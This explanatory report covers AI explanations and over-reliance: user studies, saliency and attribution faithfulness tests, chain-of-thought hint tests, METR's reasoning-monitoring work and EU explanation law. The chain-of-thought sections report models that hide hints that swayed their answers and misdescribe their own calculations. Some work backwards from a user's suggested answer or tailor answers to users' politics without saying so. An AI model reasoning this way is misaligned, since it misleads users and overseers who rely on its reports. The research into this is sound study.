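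*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested deciding first by itself. It asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half had to make their own first. Deciding first significantly increased over-reliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%. The researchers say they found no evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, which understates this result.

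### Why the results on deciding first conflict

One difference is the number of possible answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people chose from about ten ingredients, so a person's own mistake would seldom match the AI's. Spillner and colleagues' experiment had only two outcomes, so anyone who began with a wrong prediction about one of those four students then saw the AI agree. That agreement may have made the mistake harder to give up. Similarly, when one of the AI programs agreed with a quiz team's wrong first answer, the team failed to switch to an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people who had already spent time on a decision became more open to advice. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

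Studies also measure success differently. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first improved people's results with AI. As with explanations, average results can improve even while people accept more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance directly, but they combined three designs, so their main result doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

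Expertise may also affect whether deciding first reduces over-reliance. In another study that Spillner and colleagues describe, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its answer immediately. Xu and colleagues' physicians also deferred less when they decided first. The quiz players, who always answered first, gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. An expert's first answer is more likely to be right, and she has better reasons for keeping it. But the quiz study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, and in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the subject well over-relied about as much as everyone else. Those people were rating their own knowledge of university life, which is hardly comparable to training in radiology, so the effect of expertise remains unclear.

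### Intervening when trust is high

A system could also interrupt users only when they are most likely to need it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

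When a user's trust was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Making lay people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice also helped when their trust was high. When trust was below 5, an explanation supporting the AI's answer made people less likely to reject good advice.

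These results come from groups of only 20 or 30 people, in an unusually helpful setting. Users of a real system rarely find out straight away whether it was right, and they don't rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust users reported. A company that could measure users' trust might use the measurements to make them more trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against this manipulation and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

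### What checking costs

Kim and colleagues' participants took about twice as long on questions where they opened a source, 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. Averaged over right and wrong answers, adding sources to a bare answer produced about eight more correct decisions per 100 questions and took an extra 21 seconds per question. Each additional correct decision therefore took just over four minutes, which is little time for a question about medicines but a lot for one about trivia. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who decided first took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8 and were more likely to accept the AI's errors.

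People may also dislike the designs that protect them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its customers preferred could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The increase among everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

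Forcing people to think also makes them reject good advice. Going by Buçinca and colleagues' averages, the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, forcing would cause more mistakes than it prevented once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It might still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring right advice.

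### When the user can't verify the answer

All these methods assume that users can find out whether the answer is right if they make the effort. Fok and Weld think that most decisions don't allow this, whatever the explanation. Nothing in a defendant's file settles whether he will reoffend, and an AI with sound reasons can still be wrong about him. Experiments provide little evidence about such cases because, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out, they have mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. In one exception, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. More time to think may not help someone who has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

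An explanation can reveal that an AI's reasoning is wrong, for instance if it diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because wrong answers often come with believable reasons. Even when the reasoning is clearly wrong, the answer could be right, so a doctor who spots the fault still has to make her own diagnosis.

Otherwise, users have to judge whether the AI is likely to do better than they would in this kind of case. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who know that automatic exposure tends to fail in snow, so they override it there and rely on it elsewhere without checking its calculations. Photographers can learn this because they see every photograph. A judge who uses risk scores seldom finds out what happened to each defendant, so somebody else has to collect the results.

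## Technical tests: whether an explanation matches what the model did

A refused loan applicant can't check the bank's decision the way someone can check a highlighted route through a maze against the walls, so she depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. She can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it. A heat map comes from a separate calculation about the model, and a written reason is more text from the model, so either can look sensible even when the model did something foolish. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something in the model or its input and see whether the explanation changes as it should.

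### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend at all on what a model has learned. An image model is a stack of layers, and training sets the numbers in each layer, called its weights. The main test goes like this:

1. Take a trained model and compute its heat map for a photograph, such as one of a junco, a small bird.
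2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until nothing the model learned remains.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

A model with random weights can't recognise a junco. If its heat map still looks like the trained model's, the trained model's heat map can't have shown how that model recognised the bird.

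Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however much of the model the researchers scrambled. The maps from two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its maps still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but they became random almost at once in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer, a change that anyone comparing the maps by eye could have missed.

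In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The model memorised the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the model had learned what a 0 looks like.

Adebayo and colleagues think some of these methods mostly trace edges. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and found the pictures strikingly similar. People recognise a bird by its outline, so a map that traces the outline looks like evidence that the model did the same.

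Failing this test is more informative than passing it, since a map can depend on the weights and still misstate what they do. Even a failure may partly reflect the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so researchers can only look for signs that a map is wrong. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

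### What feature weights can't settle

There are mathematical proofs about feature weights as well as experiments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that seem desirable, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group. A method is linear if, for any model that just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's weight depends only on its own contribution. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, the best-known Shapley method.

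The difficulty is easiest to see in an invented credit model whose only input is income. With only one input, completeness requires its weight to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. The table shows three such models for an applicant who earns £30,000.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average score of past applicants | 60 | 60 | 60 |
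| Weight for income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her score if she earned £32,000 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

All three models give income a weight of zero. Earning more would help her under model A, make no difference under model B and hurt her under model C.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens with many inputs too, if the model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any weight and any behaviour near the applicant's case, some model has both. So without further assumptions about the model, a user who has only the weights can't be sure of beating a coin toss when judging whether raising an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. A positive weight doesn't imply that more of the input would raise the score, and a weight of zero doesn't imply that the input is irrelevant, though both readings are common. A published study of cancer trials used the second reading,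 taking values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorems don't rule out every use of these methods. The weights still accurately describe how this output differs from the average, though an applicant seldom wants to know that. The main theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. It also doesn't apply to a points scorecard, where all these methods give the right answer, but, as Rudin would say, a scorecard needs no separate explanation.

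A proof that some models mislead users doesn't show that models in use do, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether the weights that explanation methods assign to inputs revealed which way to change an input, or whether the input mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that weights for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but that weights for groups of inputs can succeed.

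Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a cruder alternative, which is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether varying one input by up to 5% ever moves the output by 1%. By their formula, each random try has at least a 40% chance of finding such an effect, so n tries find it with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five tries are enough for 92%. The number of tries rises steeply when several inputs have to change together, and would reach roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. But an applicant usually wants to know about one or two things, such as what would have happened if she had earned £2,000 more, and a bank could answer that by typing in the new figure.

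### Inserting a hint

LLMs write their own explanations, and many researchers accept them as accurate. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical AI papers, 16 did so.

The usual way to test written reasoning is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version:

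1. Ask the model open-ended questions, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint is then the likely cause, because the model is unlikely to hit on that particular wrong answer by guessing.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

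Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and others began with worked examples in which the right option was always (A). These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

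*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post critical of how people use such findings, explains the logic. If two prompts differ only in the biasing feature, and the model's answer changes although its reasoning never refers to that feature, the reasoning can't fully explain how the model reached its answer.

Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful reasoning was longer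 than the faithful reasoning, so readers could not take length as a sign of candour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes other research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while giving the hinted answer.

The score covers only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of what the model writes about its reasoning is false. Suppose a model gets 150 questions right, switches to the hinted answer on 60 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those 60. It scores 25%, but an unmentioned hint decided 45 of its 150 answers, or 30%.

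*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to try option B first and find good grounds for it. The reasoning could then report those grounds accurately and leave out only why the model began with B.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning, for example by adding a mistake, and checked whether its final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not depended on that reasoning. Results varied widely between tasks, and on most of them larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning.

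### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%), which point to an answer the model has supposedly given already, and for hints in which someone states an opinion (53.9%). Both kinds resemble ordinary conversation, and chatbot users often give them without meaning to.

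Users may also see less than researchers do. In a keyword-based count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same data and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One method might accept any mention of the hint, while another requires the reasoning to show that the answer depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. The rise from 25% in 2025 to almost 90% for the best model in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of progress, since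 the studies also used different models and may have scored them differently.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5. Every Claude model it tested was more faithful after following a wrong hint than after following a right one, and the other companies' models showed the same pattern. Young cites an extreme case in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, so the model has to address the hint. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, like the one in *CRoS*, will make models look more faithful than they are in everyday use.

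The post also notes that the newest Claude models, and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers, show only a summary of their reasoning, so its judgments of faithfulness for these models are based on the summaries. When a summary doesn't mention a hint, outsiders can't tell whether the full reasoning left it out too.

When an LLM can search a user's emails or notes, information from outside the conversation can also influence its answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this effect on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics appeared either in the user's message or in a search result, and either as a plain summary or as raw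 material such as emails. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted those whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than whether the reasoning mentioned the preference.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a search rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between messages and searches ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When a second LLM scored the same texts, every model's rate was higher, but the main findings held.

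Some of the answers that matched the user's preference may have done so by chance. In each condition, between 43% and 58% of answers matched, and a model that took one of the two sides and ignored the preference would match it about half the time. The cue probably had some effect, because Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without it. But where a match was due to chance, there was no influence for the model to report in its reasoning. Chance matches would lower the scores in every condition, so they don't obviously explain the gaps between conditions.

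### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests show that something is missing from an explanation, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out what it did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. Because the replacement is an approximation, they also suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

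When asked for 36 + 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the two results give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions in its training text but learned to add through repeated adjustments to its weights, and nothing in training ensured that the two matched.

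The model also used the last-digit path in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In one reference to a journal article, it had to supply the year of volume 36. It added 36 to a year ending in 9 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected if that feature supplied the last digit.

The schoolbook account doesn't describe how the model calculated the sum, but it does prove the answer. Anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95, so it helps with this sum in the way that Fok and Weld describe. It is a poor guide to how the model will do on other sums, because carrying digits works for numbers of any length, while combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit may not. A user who believed the account would therefore have too much confidence in the model's long additions.

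Written reasoning can go wrong in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

| The model's task | What it wrote | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | A calculation | The calculation it described |
| Find the cosine of 23423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, and it had no calculator |
| Find the same cosine, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | A calculation that led to 4 | Working backwards from 4 |

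In the last case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5 afterwards, so it divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. (The true value is about 0.755, taking the angle in radians.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. A user who had made a mistake in her own working would have seen what looked like independent confirmation of it. The researchers acknowledge that their tools could have missed a calculation in the second case.

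### What a specialist gains, and what a user gains

This kind of work can settle questions for a specialist that reading the model's output cannot. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The diagnosis had therefore helped to produce its first answer.

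This work is slow and incomplete. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person can usually work out roughly what the model did on one prompt within an hour or two, but then has to confirm it. An audit that finds a hidden influence gives developers something specific to fix, but one that finds nothing is only slightly reassuring, because the tools could easily have missed the problem. In its plain-language account of this research, Anthropic says its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

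An ordinary user can't do any of this, because she normally has no access to the model's internals and can't spend two hours on each answer. Newer tools might shorten the work. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) turns the model's activity at each step of its written reasoning into words and trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic tool that translates the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English, and reports that the translations often revealed more than the model's written reasoning did.

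However, a plain-English description of a model's internals may also be unfaithful. Anthropic's tool includes a partial safeguard, a second module that tries to reconstruct the original activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains much of the right information, but not that every sentence in it is true. Users would still need someone to test the tool and publish how often it is wrong.

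### What imperfect reasoning still reveals

Some researchers think the hint tests set the wrong standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asks whether written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad. A model that needs the scratchpad to work something out will leave its working there. It doesn't need the scratchpad when a professor's opinion gives it the answer, so it is most likely to leave hints like that out of its reasoning.

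To test this, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to decode. Some were hard enough that the models could almost never find the answer without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

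METR's criterion for faithfulness was lenient. Reasoning passed if it showed every major step, even if it misreported where the numbers came from. METR gives the example of a model that writes that it saw the calculation in a dream, which would pass. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues. To get enough data, METR used an unusual prompt that made the models rely on the clues, and it notes that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

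METR then had another LLM read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. How useful such a detector is depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model took such a shortcut in 100 of 10,000 runs, the detector would flag about 99 of them along with 376 false alarms, so only about one warning in five would be correct. This would still help a developer, who could read 475 transcripts instead of 10,000, but a user who saw a single warning would learn much less from it.

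METR's case is persuasive for long calculations and elaborate plans, which it mainly wants to detect. The influences that worry a loan applicant are usually simpler. A name, a postcode or the opinion of the person asking can sway a model without any step-by-step reasoning, so its written reasoning may well omit them. Changing the suspected influence and running the model again is a more direct test. A chatbot user can do a rough version of this by asking her question in several new conversations and including her opinion in only half of them. Answers vary somewhat between runs, so a single difference means little, but if they consistently follow her opinion, she has evidence of an influence that the written reasoning may not mention.

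## Legal record: duties to disclose and explain

A refused loan applicant in the European Union can demand an explanation from the bank, although she can't rerun its model herself with a different income. Her right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties towards the organisations that use AI systems and the staff who supervise them. EU law is fairly precise about what an explanation must contain, but there is little evidence about what people gain by asking for one.

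### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of credit. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

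Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc recounts. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself, so a company could argue that a general description of its scoring system was enough. It could also argue that a decision wasn't solely automated because an employee had approved it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, restricted this second argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This rule is realistic, because people in experiments often follow advice they are free to reject.

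### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The explanation apparently described a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal.

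An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check all this, she would also need a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different data about her would have changed the result.

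This suggestion fits the technical evidence well, because rerunning the model with a changed input is a more reliable test than reading feature weights. The words "actually applied" also in effect require a faithful explanation. The agency would break the law if it described a calculation it didn't use, even if the description was clear and plausible.

CK still has to find out whether the explanation is accurate. The expert's list would have let somebody check it, but the list contained other people's data and what the agency called trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't refuse disclosure on those grounds alone. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket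 rule.

The ruling gives the applicant an account she can follow and lets an official examine material that she may never see. This is better than writing one document for both readers, but it works only if the official has the time and skill to examine the material. CK won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to get the explanation.

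### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit.

| Duty | Who owes it | Whom it serves | Applies from |
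|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15: information about an automated decision | The organisation responsible for the data | The person affected | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 58: access to whatever an investigation needs | The same organisation | The regulator | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | The provider | The deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14: design for human oversight | The provider | The staff who supervise the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
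| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | The deployer | The person affected | August 2026 |

In the European Commission's current text of the Act, Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state what a system is for, how accurate it was in tests, and what circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well it works for particular groups of people. Providers have to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Most of this information is about performance, which may help a bank more than a description of the model's workings would, but the applicant has no right to the instructions.

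Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

Knowing that AI can be wrong is a weak remedy for over-trust. Most of the young investors in the Financial Conduct Authority's survey knew this, yet many were happy to act on AI output alone. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on providers, although the bias also depends on a system's design and on the setting in which people use it. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how long a loan officer has for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that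 the duty would be easy to enforce, since a regulator can't observe what the person supervising the system is thinking. They propose that technical standards draw on research into automation bias and hold both providers and deployers responsible.

A regulator could measure how often supervisors catch mistakes, for example by requiring a bank to slip files with known errors into the daily work and report how many the staff rejected. The Act comes closest to demanding an actual check in its rules for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. But two people shown the same high-confidence match may make the same mistake.

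Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If a person believes the decision has harmed her, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and the deployer must provide them. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right also covers a job applicant whom a manager rejected after reading an AI's ranking. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

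### When the high-risk duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, which according to the National Law Review include those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

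The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, delays three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. So the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use the right before then. Even if that argument fails, a deployer must for now explain decisions without being entitled to the instructions that would help it do so.

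A provider that puts a model on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if they learn how to improve it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

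The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank in Lyon refuses a woman a €6,000 loan in December 2026 because a credit agency's model gave her a low score. She has rights under a further law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, which member states had to apply through their own laws from 20 November 2026. If France has done so properly, she can expect the following:

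1. The bank tells her promptly that it has refused the loan, that it assessed her automatically, and how she can contest the decision and have a person assess her.
2. If she asks, the bank explains the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision.
3. She can give the bank her own point of view and have it review both the assessment and the refusal.
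4. Under the GDPR, she can get a copy of her data, normally within a month, along with an explanation of the procedure that produced her score.
5. If the replies are poor, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

Article 86 would add little here, because the other two laws already give her an explanation.

A good explanation might tell her that she scored 540 and needed 580, and that she would have scored 590 without the missed payment in March, or 555 with another €200 a month in income. If she did make the March payment, she can send the bank her statement, have the agency correct its record, and ask for a new assessment. If she missed it, she at least learns that a small pay rise would not be enough. She doesn't need to understand the model to use this information.

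She can't tell from this whether the model treats people from her neighbourhood worse than others, or how often it refuses people who would have repaid. She also can't rerun the model to confirm that she would have scored 590. The bank and its regulator are better placed to answer such questions. Taylor Wessing notes that an organisation using AI to check people's credit must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, but this duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

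These laws entitle her to have the decision reviewed, but not to the loan. The employee who reviews it may see the same low score, but will also see the bank statement, which the model didn't have. New evidence like this makes a review after a complaint more promising than routine supervision, in which a person usually sees the system's output and little else.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, warns that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse a request. It also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. The first two proposals would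 save applicants a lot of effort. The third expects too much, because a deployer such as a bank has little reason to reveal its own breaches to applicants.

### Do people use these rights?

There seem to be no published figures on how many Europeans ask for an explanation of an automated decision, how many receive a useful one, or how many then get the decision changed. Court cases are a poor substitute, because most people would not spend years in court over a cheap phone contract, as CK did. Few requests could mean that people are content, don't know their rights, or expect nothing to come of asking.

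There is better evidence about public registers, in which authorities list the algorithms they use. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about AI in 2024 and counted 433 systems. Only about 5% of them were in the national algorithm register. Some of the systems were still experiments, but a missing entry clearly does not prove that an agency uses no AI. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the government's register held 33 records in January 2025. Nobody can calculate how complete that register is without a separate count like the Dutch one.

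Private companies may do no better. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search for these documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems may avoid part of this problem. According to LexisNexis (2026), providers will have to register a system even if they argue that it isn't high-risk, so outsiders will be able to see who has claimed the exemption.

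In the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba worries that explanations to individuals may replace disclosure to the public. A company can explain a decision to one person without revealing its trade secrets, while the public learns nothing about how a government uses the system. American freedom-of-information law makes this worse because it covers only records that a public agency controls, which often excludes software the agency licenses from a company. Bloch-Wehba suggests that governments should favor suppliers that commit to openness and should require disclosure in their contracts.

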